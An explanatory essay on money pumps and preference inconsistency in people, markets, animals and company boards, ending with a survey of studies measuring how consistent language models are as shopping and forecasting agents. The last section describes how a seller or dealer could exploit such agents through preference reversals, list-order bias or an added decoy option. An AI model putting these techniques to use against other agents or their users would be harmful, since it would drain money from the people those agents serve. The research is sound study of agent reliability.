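Unlike the borrower, most of Hilton's guests lose money through ignorance. Someone with consistent preferences can still forget to ask about parking. But some customers do seem to treat identical costs differently. Laibson reports an experiment in which researchers ran 80 auctions on eBay. The average sale brought in $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14, including shipping, when shipping cost $3.99.

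Gabaix and Laibson's hotels make no profit overall, because competition passes the money from the extras on to guests as cheap rooms. Heidhues and colleagues explain why competition sometimes fails to do this. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 to run and earns $300 in fees that ordinary customers don't notice when they sign up. Banks would compete by paying new customers up to $200 to join. But if avoiding the fees takes $20 worth of effort, a payment above $20 also attracts people who want only the money and will avoid the fees. If ordinary customers are fewer than 40% of the people who might sign up, no bank will pay more than $20. Each ordinary customer then brings the bank a profit of $180, however many banks there are.

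Sellers can also profit from consumers' random mistakes. Laibson describes consumers who judge each of many identical products with some random error and buy the one that seems best. If the errors follow a bell curve, increasing the number of sellers from 10 to 1,000 only halves the mark-up, and with a million sellers it is still about a third of its level with 10. In simpler models of competition, it would fall to a hundredth with 1,000 sellers. The mark-up falls slowly because, even with many sellers, the product that seems best still seems noticeably better than the runner-up, so its seller can charge more for it.

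Wrong beliefs about what one is buying can be just as costly. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) study people who look at one earlier buyer of a lottery ticket and buy their own if that person did well. Suppose a ticket costs 99 cents and pays $1 half the time. Half of the people who look will find a winner and buy, losing 49 cents each on average. The seller makes an average of about 25 cents from every person who looks. Better odds would attract more buyers, but the seller would earn less from each.

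Rubinstein and Spiegler show that inconsistent traders can be exploited inside a market, through speculative trade in an asset that has no value of its own. A buyer might copy someone who happened to sell the asset at a profit. Paying the same price as everyone else doesn't protect the buyer, because the asset isn't worth that price to anyone who plans to keep it.

### Whether money moves away from inconsistent traders

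Inconsistent traders might also lose their wealth slowly to better ones, without anybody exploiting them. The economist Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, worked out when this happens. Their main results assume that markets are *complete*, which means that people can trade every risk, as if they could buy a ticket for each possible event that pays only if the event happens. (Complete markets are unrelated to complete preferences.) Among equally patient traders, wealth then moves to those with accurate beliefs, and the share held by those whose beliefs stay wrong shrinks towards zero.

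A simple case shows why. Two traders bet on a fair coin in every round. Each saves the same fraction of their wealth and spends all of it on tickets for heads and tails, in proportion to how likely they think each is. This is what somebody with logarithmic preferences would do. Ann thinks that heads has a 50% chance, and Ben thinks 60%. If the coin lands heads, each ticket for heads pays both of them the same, so only the amounts they bet affect their relative wealth:

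Ann's wealth ÷ Ben's wealth is multiplied by (Ann's probability for what happened) ÷ (Ben's probability for it)

Each head multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 0.5/0.6, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. A head and a tail together multiply it by 25/24, so Ann gains about 4% on Ben. If they start with equal wealth and half the flips land heads, Ann has 7.7 times as much as Ben after 100 rounds and about 730 million times as much after 1,000.

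Ben's beliefs are coherent, since his probabilities sum to 1. Cat, like the loser of the coin-flip Dutch book, incoherently gives heads 60% and tails 70%, and she divides her money between the tickets in the ratio 6 to 7. If sellers compete, she can buy the pair for $1 instead of $1.30, and her bets are the same as those of a coherent person who gives heads a 46% chance. After 1,000 rounds against her, Ann has only about 19 times as much money as Cat. Cat loses far more slowly than Ben despite her incoherence. This kind of selection rewards accuracy, and coherence helps only as far as it makes beliefs more accurate.

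Selection is also slow when the errors are small. Ann needs about 34 rounds to become twice as rich as Ben, but she would need about 3,500 if he gave heads a 51% chance. A more patient trader can also end up richer than a more accurate one. If Ben saved 98% of his wealth each round and Ann only 95%, he would have nearly three times as much as Ann after 100 rounds.

Blume and Easley showed that the results can fail when markets are incomplete, for example because of differences in saving. Suppose two people earn the same wage in equally safe jobs. One knows her job is safe and saves $500 a year. The other wrongly believes she is likely to lose hers and saves $2,000 a year. If neither can trade the risk of losing a job, after ten years the worrier will have $20,000 before interest and the other will have $5,000. In a complete market, the worrier could spend her savings on tickets that pay if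 she loses her job. They would look like a bargain to her, but she would almost always lose what she spent on them.

Complete markets require either many tickets or many rounds of trading. If ten companies may each survive or fail this year, and the price of oil may rise, fall or stay the same, there are 2¹⁰ × 3 = 3,072 combinations. Trading every risk in a single round would take a ticket for each combination. If the events happen one at a time, people need only two or three tickets at once, but the market has to reopen after every event. Completeness guarantees that each trader can bet on everything they are wrong about. The selection results assume that traders meet enough offers, so the forecast about AI can't rely on them to show that agents will.

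Traders with wrong beliefs may even earn more than others. In 1990, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann described a market with two assets that pay the same safe dividend. Erratic traders trade one of them, and their moods move its price. More sensible traders who may have to sell soon avoid that asset because of the price swings, which makes it cheaper. Suppose both assets pay $5 a year, but the steady one costs $100 and the volatile one averages $80. The volatile asset then yields 6.25% and the steady one 5%, so the erratic traders may earn more because they hold more of the volatile asset. Investors who could wait indefinitely would buy the cheaper asset and could close most of the price gap, depending on how much money they had.

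### Circular choices in animals and companies

Natural selection can favour circular choices. In 2007 the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed that an animal that maximises its fitness can violate transitivity. The following invented example is simpler than their work and shows how this can happen.

An animal has to survive two days, and on both days it can feed in the same two places. If it finds food on the first day, it can stay safely in its nest on the second. If it doesn't, it must find food on the second day or starve. There are three kinds of places:

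| Place | Chance that a predator kills it | Chance of finding food if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 10% | 100% |
| Scrub | 10% | 80% |
| Thicket | 0% | 30% |

A hungry animal on the second day should go to the meadow if it can, where it has a 90% chance of surviving. Otherwise it should go to the scrub, where it has a 72% chance. Its chance of surviving both days then depends on where it goes first:

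| Available places | Better first choice | Worse first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket and meadow | Thicket: 93.0% | Meadow: 90.0% |
| Meadow and scrub | Meadow: 90.0% | Scrub: 88.2% |
| Scrub and thicket | Scrub: 85.0% | Thicket: 80.4% |

The animal should choose the thicket over the meadow, the meadow over the scrub, and the scrub over the thicket. It can risk trying the thicket first if it can fall back on the meadow, but the scrub is a much worse fallback. An animal that always ranked the three places in the same order would be more likely to die.

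An experimenter could lead the animal in a circle by changing the available places after each choice, because the animal chooses as if today's places will still be there tomorrow. Evolution would remove the habit only if places often changed in this way.

Majority votes can also run in a circle, as on the company board that preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Such circles aren't very common. If three directors each ranked three plans at random, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce a circle, or 1 in 18. Circles would be rarer among directors who tend to agree.

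Boards can also avoid going round the circle by dropping whichever plan loses a vote, and they then settle on one of the three plans after two votes. But the result depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the winner. To get Z, the chair has the board vote first on X against Y, which X wins, and then on X against Z, which Z wins.

The simplest way to get rid of the circles is to let one director decide everything, but this can lead to worse decisions. Suppose each of the three directors has a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. A majority is then right 78.4% of the time. If being right is worth $1 million, letting one director decide costs the company an average of $84,000 per decision. Abolishing the vote is worthwhile only if the circles cost more than that on average.

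Democracies can be inconsistent over time in a similar way. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Like companies that decide by majority vote, democracies have survived harsh competition. But a company's survival is weaker evidence than it looks that these cycles do little harm. If most of its rivals also decide by majority vote, its cycles won't make it fall behind them, even if the cycles cause large losses.

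## What inconsistency has cost people

People choose inconsistently so reliably that researchers can try to exploit them and see what happens. Most have used *preference reversal*, in which somebody chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they rejected. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported it in 1971. A typical pair of bets is:

- A safe bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1.
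- A long shot, with 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50.

The safe bet and the long shot are both worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet, yet want more money to give up the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that when people name a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds.

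In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding but confirmed it. When they paid people according to their decisions, people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 26% of cases, and made the opposite reversal in 8%.

### Running the pump on purpose

Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3. A counterparty can sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3. The person ends up with neither bet and $2 less than they started with.

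Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, ran a money pump on people using real money. Each person chose between the bets in six pairs, priced all twelve bets, and later repeated both tasks. The instructions for one group said that the experimenters could make any trade that fitted the answers people gave, but didn't mention a money pump. After each run, the experimenters took each person in this group through the three trades once for every pair on which that person had reversed. The losses came out of a $7 stake. The other group did the same tasks without the pump.

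| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Each cycle of the pump takes the price gap, so multiplying the gap by the number of reversals gives a loss of roughly $7.90 a person in the first run and $2.80 in the second, a fall of 64%. The amount a pump could have taken from the other group fell by 37%, from about $9.10 to $5.70, so practice at the task explains part of the improvement. The warning seems to have done little by itself, because the pumped group reversed more often than the other group in the first run, before anybody had lost money.

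Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, tested a money pump on its own. Their 83 subjects saw one pair of bets at a time, chose between them, and named a fair price for each, knowing they would have to make any trade their answers implied. If the answers conflicted, the experimenters took them through one round of trades that lost them money, then asked about the same pair again, and repeated this until the answers agreed.

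On the first pair, 29 people reversed. They made an average of 1.7 laps, or about five trades, before stopping. Five of the 29 reversed again on the second pair, and none of the 29 reversed on the third. Another 11 people reversed for the first time on the second pair, and only one of them reversed on the third. So one of the 40 people who had already lost money reversed on the third pair, compared with six of the 43 who hadn't.

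As Braga (2003) points out in *Preference Reversal*, the subjects in this experiment had no chance of playing the bets, so their opinions of the bets didn't matter. They only had to keep their prices consistent with their choices. A subject who always named the same price for both bets would have been safe without having any view about which was better.

### Whether the lesson carries over

People who have learned to avoid a money pump also become more consistent in choices where nobody is exploiting them. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the effect extended to hypothetical choices and to lotteries over experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Their subjects stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the prices they stated. Cherry and Shogren (2007) reported that teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples was enough,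 without their losing any money.

This matters for *n* × *l* > *c* because one lesson can correct many choices. Losses in one area of a person's life could then be enough to justify correcting their choices in every area, and if an explanation works as well as a loss, the correction takes little effort.

But Cherry and Shogren also found that their subjects later put lower prices on unlikely prizes even when there was no second bet to be inconsistent with. The subjects may have been overpricing such prizes before, or they may have learned a rule of thumb, "ask for less when the odds are long", and applied it too widely. Agreement between prices and choices doesn't show which explanation is right, because people can reach it by changing either one.

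### When nobody runs the pump

In an ordinary preference reversal experiment, a reversal costs the participant very little. Experimenters usually ask for the lowest price at which the participant would sell a bet, then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least that high, the participant sells the bet at the offered price. Otherwise they play the bet.

Suppose the long shot is worth $3 to somebody who asks for $5, and every offer from nothing to $9.99 is equally likely. The mistake costs them money only if the offer falls between $3 and $5, because they then turn down more than the bet is worth to them. That has a 20% chance of happening and costs them $1 on average, so the expected cost is 20 cents. Experimenters often carry out only one of 18 decisions, picked at random, which lowers the expected cost to 1.1 cents. If the person also prices the safe bet at $3, the same mistake costs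 them $2 in one lap of the money pump, which is 180 times as much.

In 1994, the economist Glenn Harrison reported a similar calculation for an earlier experiment, with an average cost of 0.64 cents per decision. He argued that people had no reason to think harder. Braga objects that nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone, and that the cost grows with the square of the error. If the long shot is worth only $1 to the person who asks for $5, the cost is four times as high, though still less than 5 cents.

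Harrison also doubled the cost of a given mistake by halving the range of offers, and people reversed their preferences as often as before. Braga suspects that they didn't notice the cost. If so, *n* × *l* can exceed *c* without anything changing, because the agent or somebody else has to notice the loss before acting on it.

Repeated auctions make it easier for people to see what happens when they set a price. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had groups of five people offer to sell the same bet in five successive auctions. The lowest bidder sold it at the second-lowest price and the others played it. At first, 29 of 60 choices conflicted with people's prices. By the fifth auction 18 did, and conflicts in the two directions had become about equally common, as they might be if the remaining ones were random mistakes.

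The auction itself may have caused some of this. Cox and Grether found that people moved their prices towards the last market price. That price was the second-lowest of five, which is usually low, especially for long shots, whose prices vary more. Copying it would lower people's prices for the long shots, and so remove reversals, without teaching them anything about what the bets were worth to them.

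To avoid this, *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) used auctions in which the middle price set the market price. In groups of five or seven, 175 students bought and sold two bets over six rounds. The safe bet had an 81% chance of paying £4, and the long shot had a 19% chance of paying £18. Afterwards, each student chose between the two. The table shows how many students made a choice that conflicted with their prices.

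| | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

Six rounds of trading didn't reduce the number of reversals. Loomes and colleagues explain how little people lose by bidding the wrong amount in an auction. Somebody who thinks a bet is worth £3 might bid £4 for it. If the market price is £5, they don't buy, and if it is £2, they get a bargain. They pay too much only if the price falls between £3 and £4.

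A different inconsistency did shrink in the same auctions. At first, the students asked for more money to give up a bet than they would pay to get it, but the gap narrowed as they traded. A counterparty can't profit from somebody who will only buy a bet at £3 and sell it at £5. That person just misses some good deals by trading too little. Market experience didn't reduce the inconsistency that a money pump can exploit.

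However, List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, report considerable evidence that taking part in markets makes people more rational. Feedback can also help without a market. According to *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, people's answers looked like consistent preferences plus random error when the experimenters played the gambles out, even if nobody was paid. Random error couldn't explain the reversals when the gambles were purely hypothetical.

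### What a trader could have taken from shoppers

Supermarket records show how inconsistent people are outside experiments. Echenique and colleagues measure a contradiction by how much a trader could extract from it. They used two years of checkout records from the early 1990s for 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city. They totalled each household's food purchases over four-week periods and compared all 325 pairs of periods. Of the 494 households, 395 (about 80%) contradicted themselves at least once.

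For a typical contradiction, a trader could have extracted about 6% of what the household spent in the two periods involved, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. Contradictory pairs were rare, at about three per household. If those pairs never shared a period, a trader could have taken $12.80 in each of six periods, or roughly $77. That is about 1.4% of the $5,500 that a household spent on food over the two years.

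Collecting even this much would have been hard, because the trader would have had to predict each household's shopping, buy the same groceries in the other period, and store them, including ice cream. Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders drive inconsistent people out of markets.

Some of the contradictions may not be real, because the records give shelf prices and shoppers sometimes used coupons. A purchase that looks inconsistent might make sense at the price the household actually paid. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts could explain the contradictions, and couldn't rule out that every household was consistent. The test's design makes it reject consistency too rarely, but they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before it rejected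 consistency for about 5% of the contradictions.

They also simulated shoppers who spent their budgets at random. Only three or four in 494 contradicted themselves, far fewer than the real households. A random shopper who spreads money over many brands probably ends up with about the same mix each month, while a real family may buy a lot of one brand and then none. The number of contradictions is therefore a poor measure of how badly somebody shops.

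Researchers also disagree about how to measure the size of a contradiction. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on each of two days. On the first day, the other day's basket would have cost $9.90, and on the second it would have cost $5. A trader could extract 10 cents plus $5, which is 25.5% of the $20 spent. Afriat's measure puts the same contradiction at only 1%, because shrinking the first budget by 1% is enough to remove it. In the supermarket data, the typical contradiction was 2.4% on Afriat's measure and 6% when measured by the share a trader could extract. The two measures agreed less when Echenique and colleagues included longer chains of purchases.

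Longer chains also make the measure harder to compute. Purchases over 26 periods can form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four steps. In a 2013 comment on the measure, Bart Smeulders and three colleagues showed that computing the average or median over all cycles is, in general, at least as hard as solving the satisfiability problem. They suggested using the smallest value and the largest, which is the one a trader would want, because a computer can find both quickly.

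### Consistency, wealth and earnings

Inconsistent households might end up poorer even if no trader exploits them. *Who Is (More) Rational?*, a 2014 paper by the economists Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman, describes an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 decisions. In each decision, they divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked with equal chances, would pay out. The price of putting money into each account changed between decisions, so their choices could contradict each other. On average, the budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions.

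Choi and colleagues found that, among people with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, those whose consistency score was one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth. The link stayed about as strong when they also accounted for differences in preferences, beliefs and financial constraints that might affect saving.

That gap is worth far more than the $77 of groceries, but the experiment can't show that inconsistency caused it. Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a sign of decision-making ability that applies in many areas of life. Somebody who answers 25 questions about two accounts carefully may also compare mortgages carefully. If so, teaching people to answer the questions consistently wouldn't necessarily make them richer.

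In a 2010 working paper, *Inconsistency Pays?*, Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson found that inconsistent subjects had substantially higher expected payoffs than consistent ones. Their 881 subjects made 40 choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and 32 choices between gambles. Most were inconsistent over time, and most violated expected utility. The inconsistent subjects did better because most of the consistent ones were consistently impatient or cautious.

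To see how this can happen, suppose two people each choose five times between a certain $20 and a 50% chance of $60. One always takes the certain money and gets $100. The other wavers, gambles twice, and gets $120 on average. The first person hasn't made a mistake, because they prefer certainty. Expected earnings measure how close someone's choices are to those of a person who cares only about the average amount of money, and a coherent agent's choices can be far from those. So the result doesn't show that the inconsistent subjects lost nothing by their own standards.

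The psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed the literature for their 2016 article *How Bad Is Incoherence?* and found little evidence that incoherent people end up worse off. They are right that researchers have documented inconsistencies far more often than they have measured the costs. But few studies that record a preference reversal or a framing effect also measure the subjects' wealth, so costs could exist without showing up much in that literature. The Dutch data do include wealth, and they point to a cost or at least to something that goes along with one.

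### Which settings made people pay

The experimenters who ran the money pumps collected both prices and choices from each person, who had agreed in advance to trade on both. Most counterparties see only one or the other. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people whose prices contradicted their choices also had circular preferences. They offered each person a sum between the two prices that person had given, such as $4 to someone who had priced the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3, and asked them to choose between the money and each bet.

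Only 10% of the 620 cases formed a circle of preferences. In almost two thirds, people preferred the money to both bets, including the long shot they had said was worth more than the money. So a dealer who only offered swaps could have exploited about one reversal in ten. To exploit the rest, the dealer would have needed to get people to name prices and then hold them to those prices.

Loomes and colleagues argue that outside the laboratory, people usually meet an open money pump only in confidence tricks. People protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail. Someone who follows such a rule can keep all their inconsistencies and lose only the occasional good offer.

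People also get the least practice with the decisions that matter most. Braga observes that they get repeated feedback on things like newspapers and coffee, but rarely on houses or jobs. Someone who overpays by 10 cents for a daily coffee loses about $36 a year and has 365 chances to notice, while someone who overpays by 5% for a $300,000 house loses $15,000 at once. Chu and Chu's subjects needed an average of 1.7 losses on the same pair of bets to learn, and few people buy houses often enough to learn that way.

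## How consistent AI models are, and what they lose when they trade

AI models are easier to test for consistency than people, because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times without it remembering its earlier answers. Most of the recent tests are on language models, programs trained to continue a text. Companies now use these models to shop, negotiate and run small businesses.

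### Two ways to ask about a hotel

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, flats and hotel rooms. Each model read a short description of what somebody wanted, then answered two kinds of question on that person's behalf:

- What is the most they would pay for this room?
- Here are two rooms with their prices. How much would the second price have to change before they didn't mind which room they got?

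Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $260 for a room listed at $200, and up to $330 for a room listed at $300. The first room is the better deal by $30, so to be consistent, the model should also estimate that the second room's price would have to drop by $30 to make it an equally good deal.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, using a fresh session every time. They averaged the answers to each question and looked for the set of dollar values, one per item, that came closest to reproducing the averages. The table shows the best set's error as a share of the listed prices. The last column gives the number of comparisons in which answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

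| Model | Flights | Flats | Hotels | Opposite choices, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

For GPT-5.5, the gap was about $15 for flights, $52 for flats and $106 for hotels. The hotel figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the hotel test had only three rooms, at three prices each, while the flight and flat tests had about 20 items each.

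Some of the gap may not be inconsistency, because the test assumes a dollar always matters equally to the person. Someone with only $250 might offer $250 for either of two rooms while preferring one, and their answers would fail the test without contradicting each other. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with, so their results don't show whether the models are less consistent than the people they represent.

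The opposite choices in the last column are preference reversals, and a dealer could exploit them with the same three trades that experimenters used on people. But a traveller's agent doesn't usually sell rooms back to hotels. The more likely harm is that it books the worse room, and what the user loses then depends on how the agent was asked.

Ford and colleagues also tested something closer to a cycle. They asked models about moving from one offer to another, both directly and in two steps through a third offer. Suppose a model says someone would pay $20 to move from A to B and $15 to move from B to C, but only $25 to move from A to C directly. If that person would also accept $25 to move back from C to A, a dealer could collect $35 for the two steps, pay $25 for the return, and make $10 each time around the cycle.

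The direct answer and the two steps differed by more than chance in 69% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8, but in only 6% for Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen's answers may just have varied more, which would make a real difference harder to detect. The direct answer and the two steps favoured opposite offers in at most 4 of 96 comparisons for any model. So the models usually kept to a ranking but not to the dollar amounts behind it, and a dealer who can set prices can exploit inconsistent amounts even when the ranking is consistent.

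### Cycles that random error doesn't explain

An agent with one ranking and some random error will sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such error could explain the cycles that language models produce. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two American cities and the longer-lived of two radioactive isotopes. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings.

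If a single ranking lies behind a model's answers, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found more and larger violations of this rule than random error would produce, even when they compared only answers to the same wording in the same order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

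Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and answers from one of them at a time. This could give it circular preferences, like those of the company board with three directors. If a model picks one of the three directors' rankings at random for each question, it will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X each two times in three.

If the model picks a new ranking for each offer and pays a cent whenever that ranking favours a swap, a dealer can lead it round the circle. Each offer succeeds two times in three, so a swap takes 1.5 offers on average and a lap takes 4.5, compared with three if every offer succeeded. The dealer could also move the model back and forth between X and Y. Moving it from Y to X takes 1.5 offers on average and moving it back takes three, so the dealer would collect a cent every 2.25 offers on average. Neither method works if the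 model keeps one ranking throughout.

The number of rankings needed to fit a model's answers varied a lot. For the questions about the runaway car, it was nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B and one for Gemma 4 31B. Some of the extra rankings came from factual mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Cycles caused by such mistakes don't show that the model's preferences are inconsistent.

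Mixed rankings can't be the whole explanation, though, because the excess cycles also appeared in the nine of 28 combinations of model and task where a single ranking was enough or almost enough. Chawla and colleagues also point out that their method can't distinguish several rankings from errors correlated between questions.

### Why some tests find textbook choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked twelve models to choose between two investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

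Every model preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both counts. When a model preferred one investment to a second, and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. It did so in at least 95% of cases for eleven of the models and in 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A simple formula described most of the choices:

value = *r* − *β* × (*r*² + *s*²)

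Here *r* is the expected return in percent, *s* is the standard deviation, and *β* measures the model's risk aversion. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. With the *β* of 0.0031 that Buchanan and Foster estimated for Qwen 3 (8B), the values are 7.1 and 7.8, so it should choose the second. With the 0.0114 they estimated for Ministral 3 (8B), the values are 4.7 and −3.6, so it should choose the first. Both choices are coherent, though a client may dislike one of them.

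These results are compatible with those of the other two studies, mainly because the tests differ. Buchanan and Foster counted a chain as consistent if the model was more likely than not to make the right choice in each pair. A model that picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 55% of the time passes their test but breaks Chawla and colleagues' rule. Ford and colleagues' test is stricter still, because models also have to give dollar amounts that add up.

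The options were also simpler, because two numbers completely describe each investment in this experiment. A model that roughly follows one formula will never choose in a circle. Jokes and people differ in many ways at once, so different comparisons can draw attention to different features. Gemma 4 31B, which took both tests, was consistent in 97% of Buchanan and Foster's chains. In Chawla and colleagues' test, one ranking was enough to describe its choices in three tasks, but the jokes required about three rankings.

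Many models favour an option for its position. Buchanan and Foster also removed this source of inconsistency before scoring the chains, by showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results. They measured the bias by offering the same investment as both A and B. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to choosing the same letter more than 99% of the time.

They argue that this bias has no economic consequence, since the client gets the same investment either way. That is true of identical options, but they also found the bias among nearly identical ones, so a seller who controls the order of a list could use the bias to win close decisions.

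A seller could also add a bad option. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than both of the others, which should not affect the choice between those two. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to the odds between the original two changing by a factor of about 5.6. If it had chosen each half the time before, it would now choose one of them about 85% of the time. In principle, the seller could charge a small fee for a swap while the bad option is available, then remove it and charge again for the swap back. But this works only if the agent is close to indifferent between the two investments, so the fees would have to be tiny.

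### Putting a price on inconsistent forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much a trader could win from a model whose forecasts contradict each other. It treats each forecast as a price posted by an automated dealer that adjusts the price as people trade. If a trader moves the probability of an event from *a* to *b*, the trader's payoff is ln(*b*/*a*) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) dollars if it doesn't.

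Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. The trader moves the first price down to 45% and the second down to 55%, so that they add up to 100%. The trader then makes about one cent whether or not the event happens:

- If it happens: ln(0.45/0.50) + ln(0.45/0.40) ≈ 0.01
- If it doesn't: ln(0.55/0.50) + ln(0.55/0.60) ≈ 0.01

A bookmaker who sold the model both tickets at fixed prices would make 10 cents. The automated dealer loses less because its prices move against the trader. The loss also shrinks quickly as the forecasts' total gets closer to 100%. If they add up to 101% instead of 110%, the sure profit is about a hundredth of a cent. Small inconsistencies in Robert's hospital budget cause only small losses for the same reason.

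Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if a model's forecasts allowed a sure profit of at least one cent. They tried ten kinds of check on real and generated questions about news events. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed between 18% and 66% of the checks, depending on the kind of check and the source of the questions. On questions from forecasting websites, it failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite, and 56% of those that only reworded a question. The average profit was six cents a check, the same as if a model gave an event a 50% chance and its opposite 73%.

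At that rate, a trader would earn about $6 from 100 checks. No one earned this money, because o1-mini only stated forecasts and had not agreed to bet on them. The model is from 2024, and newer models may do better or worse.

The same calculation can repair the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini forecast an event and its opposite, then replaced the two answers with the consistent pair that the trader would have moved them to. Repeating this made the forecasts more consistent on the kind of check used for the repair, but didn't reliably help with other kinds or make the forecasts more accurate. Each round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds take 16 forecasts per question. The cost *c* therefore recurs with each question, and someone who only wants accurate forecasts has little reason to make the repair.

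### One conversation or many

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of training can make a language model fully coherent, because of how it chooses words. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the system then takes the most likely word or draws one at random. An agent that maximises expected utility would instead weigh the possibilities.

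In his example, a model is uncertain about the chances of two events, A and B, that can't both happen:

| How likely the model thinks these figures are | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model gives its most likely answer to each question, which is 30% for A, 40% for B and, because the last two rows agree on it, 30% for "A or B". If it trades $100 tickets at these prices, it will buy A for $30 and B for $40, sell "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the rows, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", the sum of the first two.

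Goldstein makes the same argument about preferences. A model that spreads its probability over several rankings can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 60% probability. He says any model with enough uncertainty of this kind will have this flaw.

Goldstein is right that such a model can choose in a circle, and Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that some do. But uncertainty doesn't guarantee a circle if the model takes the most likely answer, because the rankings may mostly agree. Most of the models Buchanan and Foster tested produced very few circles. Goldstein's argument is stronger for models that draw their answers at random, because a dealer can then lead them back and forth even if they have only two rankings.

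Goldstein also suggests that a model can avoid such losses within one conversation by reading its earlier answers and keeping to them, just as an agent that follows Thornley's rule remembers what it has turned down. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, noticed that models tend to do this and started a new session for every question to prevent it. They asked models about general principles and then about specific cases, and the share of answers that followed a principle shifted by an average of about 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Not all of these shifts are contradictions. For example, one question is whether people in general care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, and the matching case is which of two women a man called Peter likes, but Peter's preferences may differ from most people's.

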